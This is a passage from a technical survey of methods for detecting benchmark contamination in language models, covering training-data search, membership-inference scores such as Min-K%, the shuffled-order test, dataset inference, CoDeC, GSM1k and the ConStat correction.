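Even on one scale, the sample-specific gap depends on more than how many items the model has memorised. Suppose that a model's real ability would earn it 50% on any benchmark of the skill, and that learning this benchmark's style raises its score on fresh items to 80%. The model has also memorised half of the original items, so it gets all of those right and 80% of the rest, for a total of 90%. The sample-specific gap is 10 points and the benchmark-specific gap is 30. If the model had memorised the same items without learning the style, it would have scored 75%, and the sample-specific gap would have been 25 points. The gap is smaller when the model has learned the style because it would have got more of the memorised items right anyway.

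The gap a − b is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has memorised. It still measures how many points the model would lose on fresh items, and a − c measures the total it would lose on other benchmarks.

### Whether fresh items come from the same distribution

Nobody fully documents how a benchmark was built, so its item distribution is never exactly defined. Recht and colleagues found the distributions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 "astonishingly hard" to reproduce. They took their new ImageNet images from the same website and period as the originals and gave workers the same instructions, yet every model did markedly worse. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the drop almost disappeared. A detail of image selection thus changed scores as much as a serious leak might have. They compared many models because a single model would not have let them separate the adaptivity gap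 from the distribution gap.

Haimes and colleagues required their new TruthfulQA items to pass four checks:

- Models too old to have seen TruthfulQA had to find both sets about equally hard.
- The new items had to resemble one another in meaning about as much as the old ones did.
- A trained classifier had to be unable to tell old items from new.
- People who saw two old items and a new one had to be unable to pick out the new one.

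The classifier was right 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and people were right 31% of the time, against 33%. The new items passed all four checks, which means only that the checks detected no difference. The margin of error in the difficulty comparison was more than 7 points for two of the three older models. Haimes and colleagues say that nobody can establish a common origin with certainty. They did not attempt the adversarial part of TruthfulQA because nobody can draw new items from its distribution. Its creators had discarded questions that a particular version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and that version is no longer available.

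Results on altered items are even harder to interpret. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* treats failure on fresh or altered items as evidence that a developer trained on data resembling the benchmark but not on its test items. But training on similar data should help with fresh items from the same distribution, so failure on those suggests that the model memorised test items instead. Altered items may no longer belong to that distribution. MaxxBench, for example, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the programming benchmark DeepSWE. On the altered tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Memorised solutions, habits that suit only the original tasks, or harder tasks could explain these drops. Harder tasks would also explain why the two scores fell by similar amounts.

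When new items only roughly match the old ones, comparing models is more reliable than looking at one model's drop in score. If one model loses 15 points on the new items and another with the same original score loses none, the difficulty of the new items cannot fully explain the loss, because both models were tested on the same items.

### Whether other benchmarks share the skill

The score c is informative about a skill only if the other benchmarks measure that skill. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined this for 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Two benchmarks of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked models as similarly as two benchmarks of the same capability. Benchmarks with the same task structure or score format sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks that supposedly measured the same thing. A tester who chooses another benchmark by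 the skill in its description may therefore be comparing benchmarks that share a format rather than a skill.

A gap can also arise because the model is unfamiliar with the other benchmark's task. According to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), GSM8K and MathQA ranked models differently when the models were tested directly, but the rankings became much more consistent after reinforcement learning had adapted every model to each task. Some of the apparent difference in mathematical skill evidently came from how well prepared the models were for each task.

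Even if two benchmarks test only roughly the same skill, b − c still describes how much of the model's advantage carries over from one to the other. It does not show that the model lacks the skill in general. Showing that would require evidence from several benchmarks that differ in format and source.

Another way to make c easier to interpret is to change one thing at a time. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, did this with SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They used the original procedure to collect new questions about Wikipedia, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They scored over 100 models by F1, which measures word overlap between a response and the accepted answer. Scores on the new Wikipedia questions were close to the original ones, despite years of competition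 on the same test set. Average model scores fell by 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. Human scores fell by at most 3 points, so the passages were not much harder in themselves.

An adjustment based on reference models would have hidden most of this result. The models as a group did worse on Amazon reviews, so H would have included their shared drop as a difference in difficulty, leaving a typical model with a benchmark-specific gap of about zero. The human scores show that the drop was mostly a weakness the models shared.

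## Tests for whether particular items were in the training data

A model that scores lower on fresh items than on the original ones had some advantage on the originals, but the drop alone does not show where that advantage came from. Presence tests search the training data or look for traces of the items in the model's behaviour. Their null hypothesis is that the model never trained on the items. Most of these tests compare the items with other text, and if that text is badly chosen, the test can end up measuring the model's familiarity with the items' style instead of its exposure to the items themselves.

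### Searching the training text

Anyone who has the training text can search it. The procedure in *Infini-gram mini* takes every 50-character substring of an item that starts at the beginning of a word. If S is the set of these substrings, the share with a match is

η = (number of substrings in S that occur at least once in the corpus) / |S|.

An item counts as clean if η is below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or more. The search covers the question, or the passage in a reading-comprehension benchmark, because answers are often too short to identify an item. Other studies match runs of words or tokens, known as n-grams. Braun points out that these studies use n-grams of different lengths and clean the text differently, so their rates are not directly comparable.

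Small edits lower η sharply. A question of 200 characters has about 28 such substrings, and changing one word in the middle breaks about ten of them. An otherwise exact copy with that change has an η of about 64%, which makes it suspicious instead of dirty. Three well-spaced changes break nearly every substring, so the item counts as clean. Decontamination filters that match text have the same weakness, so they remove few semantic duplicates.

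The table shows the percentage of dirty items in four bodies of text: the Pile, a training corpus from 2020; DCLM-baseline, a much larger one with text up to 2022; and two web crawls from early 2025.

| Benchmark | Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl | February 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| SQuAD | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
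| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| MBPP | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| GPQA (all 448 items) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| HumanEval | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| HellaSwag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These rates describe public text, which may differ from a given model's training data. A developer may filter a crawl before training on it, or add private data that outsiders cannot search. The rates also change sharply between crawls only weeks apart, so one crawl is a poor guide to the training data of a model that used several.

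The high figures for SQuAD and MMLU mean different things because the search looked for the Wikipedia passages in SQuAD but the questions themselves in MMLU. A SQuAD match therefore shows that a model could have read the article, which is true of almost any language model, but not that it saw the questions. Across all the benchmarks, 83% of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline had the question and the correct answer together in the benchmark's own format, compared with 58% in the January crawl, where another 30% had the question without its answer. False matches made up 1% to 3% and mostly involved very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which matched a line in an unrelated conversation.

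Contamination results depend heavily on the method and the corpus. For HellaSwag, *Infini-gram mini* found no dirty items in any corpus it searched, whereas Meta reported high overlap with the training data of Llama 3.

### Scores from token probabilities

Most developers don't release their training text, so investigators look for traces of it in the model. Training on a text raises the probability that the model assigns to each of its tokens, given the tokens before it. The average surprise over a text x of N tokens is its loss:

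L(x) = −(1/N) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}).

A membership inference test checks whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest version flags a text as seen if the model's loss on it falls below a threshold. This requires the probabilities the model assigns to that text, so it cannot be used with services that return only generated responses.

The difficulty is that plain, predictable text has a low loss whether or not the model has seen it. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the least likely tokens. Their reasoning was that an unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while a text it has trained on contains fewer. Their score, Min-K%, is

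Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}),

where the sum runs over the k% of tokens with the lowest probability and E is the number of those tokens. With k = 20, the value they used, a ten-token question contributes its two least likely tokens. If their probabilities are 0.05 and 0.10, the score is −2.65. If they are 0.001 and 0.02, it is −5.41, and the question looks less familiar. The method still has trouble with bland text: according to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), it tends to classify unseen text made of common words as training data.

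Neither score comes with a p-value. The investigator has to set the threshold using texts already known to be in or out of the training data, and the false positive rate holds only for texts like those. Researchers therefore usually report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Shi and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.72 for Min-K% and 0.67 for plain loss on WikiMIA, a collection they built from Wikipedia pages about events. The seen pages dated from before 2017 and the unseen ones from 2023 or later, after the models' training.

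This guarantees that the pages labeled unseen were not in the training data, but it also makes the two groups differ in the events they describe and the vocabulary they use. Braun trained a classifier to tell the groups apart from features of the text, using nothing the tested model had computed except its representation of single tokens. The classifier was right about 86% of the time. Min-K%'s AUC of 0.72 on the same pages is therefore no evidence that it detects training, since a score that responds only to topic or period could reach it. Researchers still use WikiMIA. For example, *Gap-K%* (2026) introduces a newer score of the same kind and evaluates it on that collection and on a second benchmark built from the Pile.

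When the seen and unseen texts are random parts of one corpus, these methods barely beat chance. Duan and colleagues, cited by Braun, found this when they compared the training and test portions of the Pile on models of up to 12 billion parameters. They attributed it to the size of the corpus, which the models went through about once, and to near-duplicates that make seen and unseen texts hard to tell apart. Braun also reports an experiment in which Min-K% had an AUC of 0.475 on a benchmark planted once in a model's training data and 0.496 on one planted twice.

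### The ordering test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) needs no second set of texts because it compares a benchmark with shuffled copies of itself. Most benchmarks are files of items in an arbitrary order. The items are called exchangeable if every order was equally likely before publication. In that case, a model that never trained on the file should not, on average, assign a higher probability to the published order than to a random shuffle, but a model that did train on it may have learned which item follows which.

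The investigator joins all the items into one long text and records its log probability under the model, ℓ_0. The next step is to shuffle the items m times and record ℓ_1, …, ℓ_m. The null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the dataset. If it is true and the items are exchangeable, the published order is just one more random order, so ℓ_0 is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 values (ignoring ties). Let k be the number of shuffles that the model finds at least as likely as the published order. Each value of k from 0 to m then has probability 1/(m + 1), and the probability of getting k or fewer is

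p = (k + 1)/(m + 1).

With 99 shuffles, a published order that beats all of them gives p = 1/100 = 0.01. If four shuffles do at least as well, p = 5/100 = 0.05, and if twelve do, p = 0.13. The numerator includes 1 for the published order itself. Without it, the first case would give p = 0, although a clean model produces that result once in a hundred tests. The smallest possible p-value with 99 shuffles is 0.01, and reaching 0.001 requires at least 999 shuffles.

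To get smaller p-values with less computation, Oren and colleagues divide the file into r blocks of neighbouring items and shuffle only within each block. For block i, they compute s_i, the log probability of the published order minus the average log probability of the shuffled orders. Under the null hypothesis, the s_i have an expected value of zero, and a one-sided t-test checks whether their mean is greater than zero. This version uses the size of the difference in log probability as well as the rank of the published order, but it assumes that the items are independent draws and that there are enough blocks for the t-test's approximation to hold.

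"Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models" evaluated its contamination test on a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text with ten test sets planted in it. The three sets planted only once gave p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, so the test missed them all. The other seven, each planted at least 10 times, gave p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or below. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

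Among real models from 2023 and earlier, the clearest result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy. Oren and colleagues reported 38 p-values, and a simple correction for that many tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.05/38, or about 0.0013. They call the result borderline and don't treat it as proof.

The guarantee fails if the items were published in a meaningful order. MMLU consists of 57 files, and on 14 of them the test flagged GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical papers. Neither model's training data can have included the questions, so those files probably have some deliberate or incidental order, such as related questions placed next to each other. Oren and colleagues dropped these files, and they ask benchmark developers to shuffle items before publishing and to state that they did.

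Shuffling does not change the items themselves, so the ordering test will not flag a model that has learned only the benchmark's style. The test is therefore unusually specific to the file, but a developer can easily evade it by accident. Mixing the items into other data in random order, as is normal in fine-tuning, removes the signal even though the model still learns the answers.

### Dataset inference

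A weak signal in each item can become a strong one over a whole dataset. Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues developed for language models, uses this fact. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, describe its steps:

1. Collect a suspect set and a reference set that the model has certainly not seen.
2. Compute several membership scores, such as loss and Min-K%, for every item in both.
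3. On one part of the data, fit a weighted sum of the scores that best separates the two sets.
4. On the rest, use a one-sided t-test to check whether the suspect items look more like training data than the reference items do.

The null hypothesis is that the model did not train on the suspect set, and a p-value below 0.1 counts as a detection. The method needs token probabilities and a reference set from the same distribution as the suspect set.

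Suppose training on an item raises its combined score by a tenth of a standard deviation. A seen item then outscores an unseen one only 53% of the time, so the score is useless for judging single items. With 1,000 items in each set, however, the standard error of the difference in means is √(2/1,000) = 0.045 standard deviations. The average difference of 0.1 is 2.2 times as large, which gives a p-value of about 0.013. But a model that has seen neither set would produce the same p-value if the suspect items were a tenth of a standard deviation more predictable than the reference items, and adding items would lower the p-value in both cases.

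A variant called post-hoc dataset inference replaces the reference set with synthetic text. A small model learns to imitate the suspect documents and writes new endings for them. One classifier tries to tell real endings from synthetic ones by the text alone, and another also uses the audited model's membership scores. If the scores help, the audited model has probably trained on the real documents. This works only when the synthetic endings closely resemble the real ones. Zarzecki and colleagues gave the imitating model 2,000 documents, a realistic number for a benchmark, and the text-only classifier separated real from synthetic endings with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.90. Only 12 of 32 verdicts were correct. When the imitating model was trained on nearly the whole corpus, the text-only AUC fell to about 0.55 and correct verdicts rose to 23.

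### CoDeC and the effect of context

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) proposes CoDeC, a method that needs token probabilities but no reference set. CoDeC measures how a model's predictions for an item change when another item from the same dataset comes before it. If the dataset is unfamiliar, the extra item usually improves the predictions by showing the dataset's format and vocabulary. A model that has already learned these gains little, and the extra text may interfere with its recall of memorised text. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items whose tokens have a lower average log probability with the extra item than without it. If the extra item lowers the average for 850 of 1,000 items, the score is 85%.

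CoDeC has no formal null hypothesis or p-value. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning and advise comparing models on the same dataset, because the score for an unseen but very varied dataset can reach 60%. On models with public training data, CoDeC separated datasets used in training from datasets published later with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%.

That figure concerns whole datasets, and several results indicate that CoDeC responds to a dataset's style more than to its individual items. After Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it had never seen. OLMo 7B's scores settled near their final values after about 2% of its training, when the model cannot have read most of the text being tested. Zawalski and colleagues say that a high score does not prove the dataset was in the training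 data, since training on closely related data has the same effect.

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) overlooked this when they applied the test in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*. Qwen3-4B scored 46% on the competition problems in MATH, against 15% for an older model whose training data predates the benchmark, and they concluded that Qwen3-4B could solve much of the test set by recall. But 46% is within the range that Zawalski and colleagues observed for unseen data, and familiarity with competition problems in general would also raise the score. Senatorov and colleagues also made a version of GSM8K with the same word problems but new definitions of the arithmetic operators. All five models scored 0% on it, even though the stories were no less familiar than before. The most likely explanation is that the first example showed the models the unusual new format, which helped with every item.

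### When a difference in style passes for exposure

For a test that compares suspect items with reference items, the average difference in membership scores has, roughly, three parts:

difference = (difference in the text itself) + (difference in familiarity with the style) + (effect of training on the items).

A model's results on two sets of items can differ for three reasons. The text itself may differ, for example if one set uses plainer language. The model may have practised one kind of question more than the other, which is how benchmark-specific contamination arises. Or the model may have memorised particular items. If both sets are random samples from the same item distribution, the first two effects cancel on average. Otherwise, a test for memorised items can flag a model that has only learned the benchmark's style.

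Zarzecki and colleagues checked how often such errors happen. They ran dataset inference, its post-hoc variant and CoDeC on 25 models of up to 27 billion parameters, most of them instruction-tuned (trained further to follow requests). Of 335 verdicts with a known right answer, 201 (60%) were correct.

Dataset inference was correct in 28 of 32 verdicts under favourable conditions, with random samples from the training and test portions of four parts of the Pile. CoDeC flagged every sample, seen or unseen, so it was right half the time.

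The results were worse for OLMo 2, a family of open models whose fine-tuning data included the official training set of GSM8K but not those of MMLU or DROP. Zarzecki and colleagues tested three sizes of the model on the training and test sets of all three benchmarks. Dataset inference flagged every training set and no test set, regardless of whether the model had been trained on it. It got 12 of 18 right, fewer than the 15 it would have got by always answering "not trained". This is probably because official training and test sets can differ in difficulty, style or construction, so one is not a proper reference for the other. CoDeC got 9 of 18 right. It missed the GSM8K training set in two of the three sizes and, also in two, flagged the GSM8K test set, which the model had not been trained on.

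These labels may also contain errors. Zarzecki and colleagues count MMLU as unseen because it was missing from the fine-tuning data, but the search of DCLM-baseline shows that ordinary web text can contain many of its questions. The errors would have to be large to account for the test's poor result, however, since the test flagged DROP in the same way.

Zarzecki and colleagues also applied the methods to models whose training data is secret. Gemma 3 was the only family that dataset inference did not flag on the GSM8K training set, and they infer that Google probably did not train it on that set. Because the method gave false positives on OLMo 2, the positive results for the other families are weak evidence that they were trained on it. A difference between families on the same items is better evidence, because the text is the same for all of them, but one family may have been trained on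 more word problems of other kinds.

The remedy is a reference set matched to the suspect set in source and date. Under Braun's strict requirement, someone who sees only an item's text should do no better than chance at guessing which set it came from. An experimenter who controls the training can meet this requirement exactly by adding a random half of a benchmark to the training data and withholding the other half. Otherwise, the investigator can use a held-out part of the same source or commission new items to match the old ones. In either case, the investigator should first test whether a classifier can tell the two sets apart from the text alone. Such a classifier was about 50% accurate on the two parts of the Pile that Braun examined, so a comparison there is reasonable. It was 86% accurate on WikiMIA, for which Braun's procedure gives no verdict.

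Matching the two sets has limits. A classifier with accuracy near 50% rules out only the differences it can detect. A held-out set published alongside the benchmark may have leaked with it, and if the model has seen both, the test finds no difference. Few benchmarks have a suitable unseen counterpart. Braun recommends that developers set aside a random part of each new benchmark at release, which would provide one for future benchmarks but not for GSM8K or MMLU. Even when the sets match, the remaining signal may be too weak to detect.

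### Exposure that the tests miss

Braun's own method illustrates the last problem. It uses activations, the numbers that a model computes internally, taken after the model has processed a question but before it receives the answer. At each layer, a simple classifier is used to separate suspect items from reference items. Any pattern found when comparing two halves of the reference set can come only from differences in the text, so the method subtracts it.

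Braun applied the activation test to models released by Oren and colleagues, whose training data they had planted with 7 or 50 copies of a random part of the physical-reasoning benchmark PIQA. One of the four comparisons gave a p-value of 0.0075, but it was for the model with 7 copies, not 50, and it depended on how the reference set was split. When Braun allowed for the randomness of the split, that p-value rose to 0.0745 and none of the four comparisons was significant. Oren and colleagues' ordering test had returned a p-value too small for the computer to represent on a model with 50 copies of the same items. A null result from the activation test is therefore weak evidence that the items were not in the training data.

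Tests that rely on generated responses can miss recent and repeated exposure too. In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Sela (2026) studied CDD, which works even on services that return only text. The model answers a question once by always taking the most likely token, then 50 more times with some randomness. If many of the 50 responses nearly match the first, the model has probably memorised an answer.

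Sela fine-tuned models of 70 to 410 million parameters on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, adding some items to the training data 1, 5 or 10 times. The clean items were a random sample from the same benchmark, so style could not distinguish them from the added items. For some models, the fine-tuning updated all parameters. For others, it used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters and uses fewer computing resources. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K items that each method classified correctly for the largest model after three passes through the data. Guessing gives 50%. Perplexity is equivalent to loss.

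| Parameters trained | Copies of each item | CDD | Perplexity | Min-K% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (LoRA) | 1 | 50 | 58 | 60 |
| 0.2% (LoRA) | 10 | 51 | 78 | 77 |
| 6% (LoRA) | 1 | 50 | 75 | 74 |
| 6% (LoRA) | 10 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| All | 1 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| All | 10 | 96 | 100 | 100 |

CDD worked only when the model had memorised items well enough to repeat them. In the second row, the model had trained on each item 30 times. It had learned from the items, since perplexity detects the exposure, but its responses still varied from sample to sample. Across all three benchmarks, CDD exceeded 55% in 7 of 27 conditions, perplexity in 26 and Min-K% in 25. Sela chose the thresholds that worked best on the items being classified, so the lower figures are slightly too high.

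Loss and Min-K% do much better here than on the Pile because these models had just been trained several times on a few hundred items. Text that a model sees only once or twice during pretraining is much harder to detect. *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks* (Mathis, 2025) tested this more realistic case with MathCONTA, a set of 100 mathematics problems. Half came from OpenWebMath, a public collection on which all four tested models had trained. The other half came from German-language printed textbooks, posts made after the models' training, or Mathis directly. The two halves had the same mix of problem types, and Mathis copied formatting quirks from the seen problems into the unseen ones.

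After tuning on 70 problems, Min-K% was the most accurate of six methods on the other 30. It was right in 56% of cases across the four models (95% confidence interval 48% to 64%), which is compatible with either guessing or a weak ability to detect exposure. Combining the methods did not help.

Likelihood-based tests also fail when test items are reworded or translated. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four models on Arabic translations of MMLU test items. English scores rose by 3 to 11 points, but a refined version of Min-K% did no better than chance.

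### What a positive or a null result supports

What follows from a result depends on the test that produced it.

| Test | What a positive result supports | What a null result leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap search | The searched text contains the item's wording | Reworded copies, or copies in data outside the search |
| Loss or Min-K% | The model finds the text unusually predictable | A few exposures in pretraining, or exposure to reworded items |
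| Ordering test | The model trained on the items in their published order, if that order was random | One or two copies, or items in another order or wording |
| Dataset inference | The suspect and reference sets differ; the cause is exposure only if they match in every other way | An effect too weak for the number of items, or a reference set that also leaked |
| CoDeC | The model already knows the dataset's patterns | Exposure that did not change how the model uses context |

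None of the results in the table measures how much scores were inflated, even where the p-value is very small. MathCONTA shows that the link between exposure and scores can be uncertain even when the exposure is known. The four models solved 28% of the problems they had seen and 20% of the others. The standard error of that gap would be about 4 points if all 400 answers were independent, but it is probably larger because the models answered the same 100 problems. Mathis concludes that contamination is unlikely to be the main cause of models' recent progress in mathematics. The experiment is too small to settle that, and the models solved almost none of the 40 hardest problems, seen or unseen, so those problems could not reveal a gap.

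An overlap search can give only an upper bound on how much contamination inflates a score. Suppose a share q of the items was in the training data, the model's accuracy on fresh items is b, and seeing an item in training helps only with that item. Even if the model memorised every exposed item, its score would rise by at most q(1 − b). For MMLU, with 27.7% of its items found in DCLM-baseline, and a model with b = 80%, the bound is 5.5 points. The bound may not hold if the search missed reworded copies, and calculating it requires b, which tests for the presence of items can't measure.

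## Tests for whether a score holds on fresh items

A performance test compares a model's score on the original items with b, its accuracy on items it cannot have seen. The gap between the two has two parts:

observed gap = inflation + difference in difficulty.

The gap between scores on old and new items combines inflation from contamination with any difference in difficulty, and the tester sees only the total. If the new items are 5 points harder, a clean model shows a 5-point gap. If they are 5 points easier, 5 points of real inflation go undetected. Differences of this size easily arise by accident. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of current Australian clinical policy, has 30 public items and 112 private ones, and 28 models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public ones. A leak of the public items would have raised scores on them. If the public items had been the easier ones, most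 of the models would have looked contaminated.

### Three ways to build the comparison set

A tester can reword the original items, have people write new ones by the original method, or have a language model generate them.

Rewording changes the language of each item but keeps its facts, numbers and answer. Each new item is paired with an original, so a hard question lowers both scores and part of the noise cancels when they are compared. But rewording can make an item harder by adding an ambiguity or removing a hint. Rewording also leaves much of the inflation in place, because a model that has learned an item's content often recognises it in other words. In multiple choice, the text of the answer may also stay the same. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, reworded the questions in ARC-Challenge but kept the options, so a model that had memorised the text of the right option could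 still pick it.

Writing new items by the original method comes closest to the definition of fresh items, but it is slow and expensive. The new writers may also work slightly differently from the old ones, and nobody knows in advance how large the resulting bias is or whether it raises or lowers scores. Recht's group followed the ImageNet procedure closely and still ended up with a harder set.

Generated items cost far less. Dekoninck and colleagues paid about $300 to have GPT-4 Turbo reword four benchmarks and write about 1,000 new items for each. They showed it a few different original items in each request and removed near-copies from the results. Some generated items are paired with wrong answers, which should lower every model's score by about the same amount. A more serious problem is that a model probably finds its own items easy, so Dekoninck and colleagues consider their results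 for GPT-4 Turbo unreliable. A program that puts new numbers into a template avoids both problems, but it covers only a very small part of the item distribution.

### GSM1k, a rebuilt GSM8K

GSM1k is the best-known handmade rebuild of a language benchmark. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, spent about $180,000 on 1,205 new word problems to match GSM8K. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve, without help from a chatbot. A second person then solved each of the 2,108 resulting problems without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept the 1,419 for which the two answers agreed. A final audit left 1,375, and the researchers discarded more until the answers matched GSM8K's in size.

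Three checks compared the new problems with GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones, a difference well within the noise. Two models trained only on text older than GSM8K did about equally well on both sets. This last check is weak because even the largest version of GPT-2 solves fewer than 1% of the problems in either set, too few to show which set is harder.

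The largest drop among 63 models was 8.0 points, for Yi-6B-Chat, which scored 43.7% on GSM8K and 35.7% on the new problems in GSM1k. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models also did worse on GSM1k. The strongest models of the time did about as well or better on GSM1k. GPT-4o scored 93.1% on GSM8K and 92.9% on GSM1k, and Claude 3 Opus did 2.2 points better on GSM1k. For a mid-range model, the standard error of the gap is about 2 points, and only about six of the 63 gaps remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Zhang and colleagues therefore rely more on the pattern within model families than on any single result.

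Dekoninck and colleagues object that slight differences between GSM8K and GSM1k may explain part of the drop, and Zhang and colleagues also warn that the sets are "not identically distributed". Comparing models with similar GSM8K scores partly answers the objection. Phi-2 scored 56.6% on GSM8K and lost 6.3 points on GSM1k, while Llama-2-70B scored 55.2% and lost 0.8. Harder problems would probably have lowered both models' scores, so most of Phi-2's drop needs another explanation.

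The prompt also affects the result. Zhang and colleagues normally put five solved problems from GSM8K's official training set before each question. When they used solved problems from elsewhere and a different answer format, Phi-2's drop shrank to 3.4 points and Llama-3-8B's from 5.4 to 1.3. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL went from a gain of 3.1 points to a drop of 6.4. It scored only 18.7% on GSM8K with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second, so many of its answers to the first were probably correct but in a format that the marking program could not read. A tester who sees an unusually low score should check the format before interpreting the gap.

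A lower score on GSM1k than on GSM8K does not establish that a model trained on GSM8K's test items. Models that were more likely to generate those items tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL scored 7.2 points lower on GSM1k, although it gave the GSM8K test items a fairly low probability. The Llemma models gave them a high probability but scored almost as well on GSM1k, and their developers had found a few GSM8K items in the training data.

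Zhang and colleagues suggest two other causes: developers may have trained on data that resembles GSM8K, or chosen model versions by their GSM8K scores. Training on similar data can explain a drop only if GSM1k differs from GSM8K in some way that the checks missed.

GSM1k could stay fresh only while it was private. Zhang and colleagues promised to release it by June 2025, so it may not be a reliable comparison set for models trained since then.

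### Correcting for difficulty

The comparison of Phi-2 with Llama-2-70B uses one model to estimate how much harder the new items are for another. *CoEval* (2026) reports a similar correction. It trained a small model to memorise 200 items from SciQ, a set of science questions. The model then scored 100% on those items and 74% on 100 fresh ones, a gap of 26 points. Before this training, it had scored 62.5% on the original items and 53% on the fresh ones, so the original items were already about 10 points easier for it, and memorisation accounts for the remaining 16 points or so.

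With so few items, the standard error of those 16 points is about 7 points if the errors are independent. The subtraction is also valid only if a 10-point difference in difficulty for a weak model is still 10 points for a stronger one. Recht and colleagues found that this was false on CIFAR-10, where weaker models lost far more accuracy on the new images than stronger ones did.

The test that Dekoninck and colleagues call ConStat avoids this assumption by estimating the whole curve that relates the two scores. As before, S_D(M) and S_R(M) are model M's scores on the original and reference benchmarks, and H = F_D⁻¹ ∘ F_R turns a reference score into an expected original score. The procedure has four steps:

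1. Score the reference models on both benchmarks. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 models and added an imaginary one that guesses at random, which anchors the lower end of the curve.
2. Sort the scores on each benchmark separately and pair them by rank, the lowest with the lowest and so on. This gives pairs (x_k, y_k), with x_k from the reference benchmark and y_k from the original.
3. Fit a smoothing spline, a flexible curve that minimises Σ(y_k − H(x_k))² + λ∫H″(x)² dx. The first term keeps the curve close to the points and the second penalises sharp bends. Cross-validation, which checks how well a curve predicts points left out of the fit, sets the balance λ.
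4. Subtract H(S_R(M)) from S_D(M).

Sorting pairs the scores by rank, as the definition of H requires, so the two scores in a pair may come from different models. It also makes the test less sensitive to noise. In simulations where each reference model's quality varied slightly between the benchmarks, a version without sorting produced too many false positives.

In the illustration from the second section, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark and 72% on the original. Suppose five reference models have sorted scores of 25, 45, 60, 75 and 90 on the reference benchmark and 10, 24, 37, 55 and 80 on the original. A score of 60 is the third of five, so F_R(60) = 3/5. The third score on the original is 37, so the expected score is F_D⁻¹(3/5) = 37%. The estimated inflation is 72 − 37 = 35 points. Subtracting 60 from 72 would have given only 12 points, because the original benchmark is much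 harder than the reference.

The null hypothesis is that the inflation, S_D(M) − H(S_R(M)), is at most δ. To test it, ConStat repeatedly resamples both the reference models and the items, and estimates the inflation each time. The 95% lower bound on the inflation is 2m − q, where m is the mean of these bootstrap estimates and q is their 95th percentile. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, the mean was 8.25 points and the bound 4.48, so q must have been about 12.0. The p-value is the smallest p for which the lower bound at confidence level 1 − p is still at least δ. With δ = 0, it was 0.0015 for Mistral-7B.

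When Dekoninck and colleagues resampled only the items in a simulation, treating the curve as if it were known exactly, the p-values for a clean model clustered near 0 and 1.

### How well ConStat works

Dekoninck and colleagues validated ConStat on models they had contaminated themselves. They fine-tuned Phi-2 and the instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B on half of one benchmark at a time, varying the learning rate, the number of passes and whether the items were reworded. They discarded nine of the 70 resulting models because training had ended in a sudden failure. When ConStat used generated items for comparison, it flagged 60 of the other 61 models (98.4%). The next best method, Min-K%, flagged 70.5%, even though its threshold had been tuned on the unused half of each benchmark, which a real investigator could not do. When ConStat used reworded items for comparison, it flagged 89.1% of the 46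 models trained on the original wording.

All 61 models were contaminated, so these figures can't be used to estimate a false positive rate. The evidence on false positives comes from the simulations, where ConStat's p-values for clean models were distributed about as they should be. Comparing the two scores directly often flagged a clean model when the original benchmark was slightly easier.

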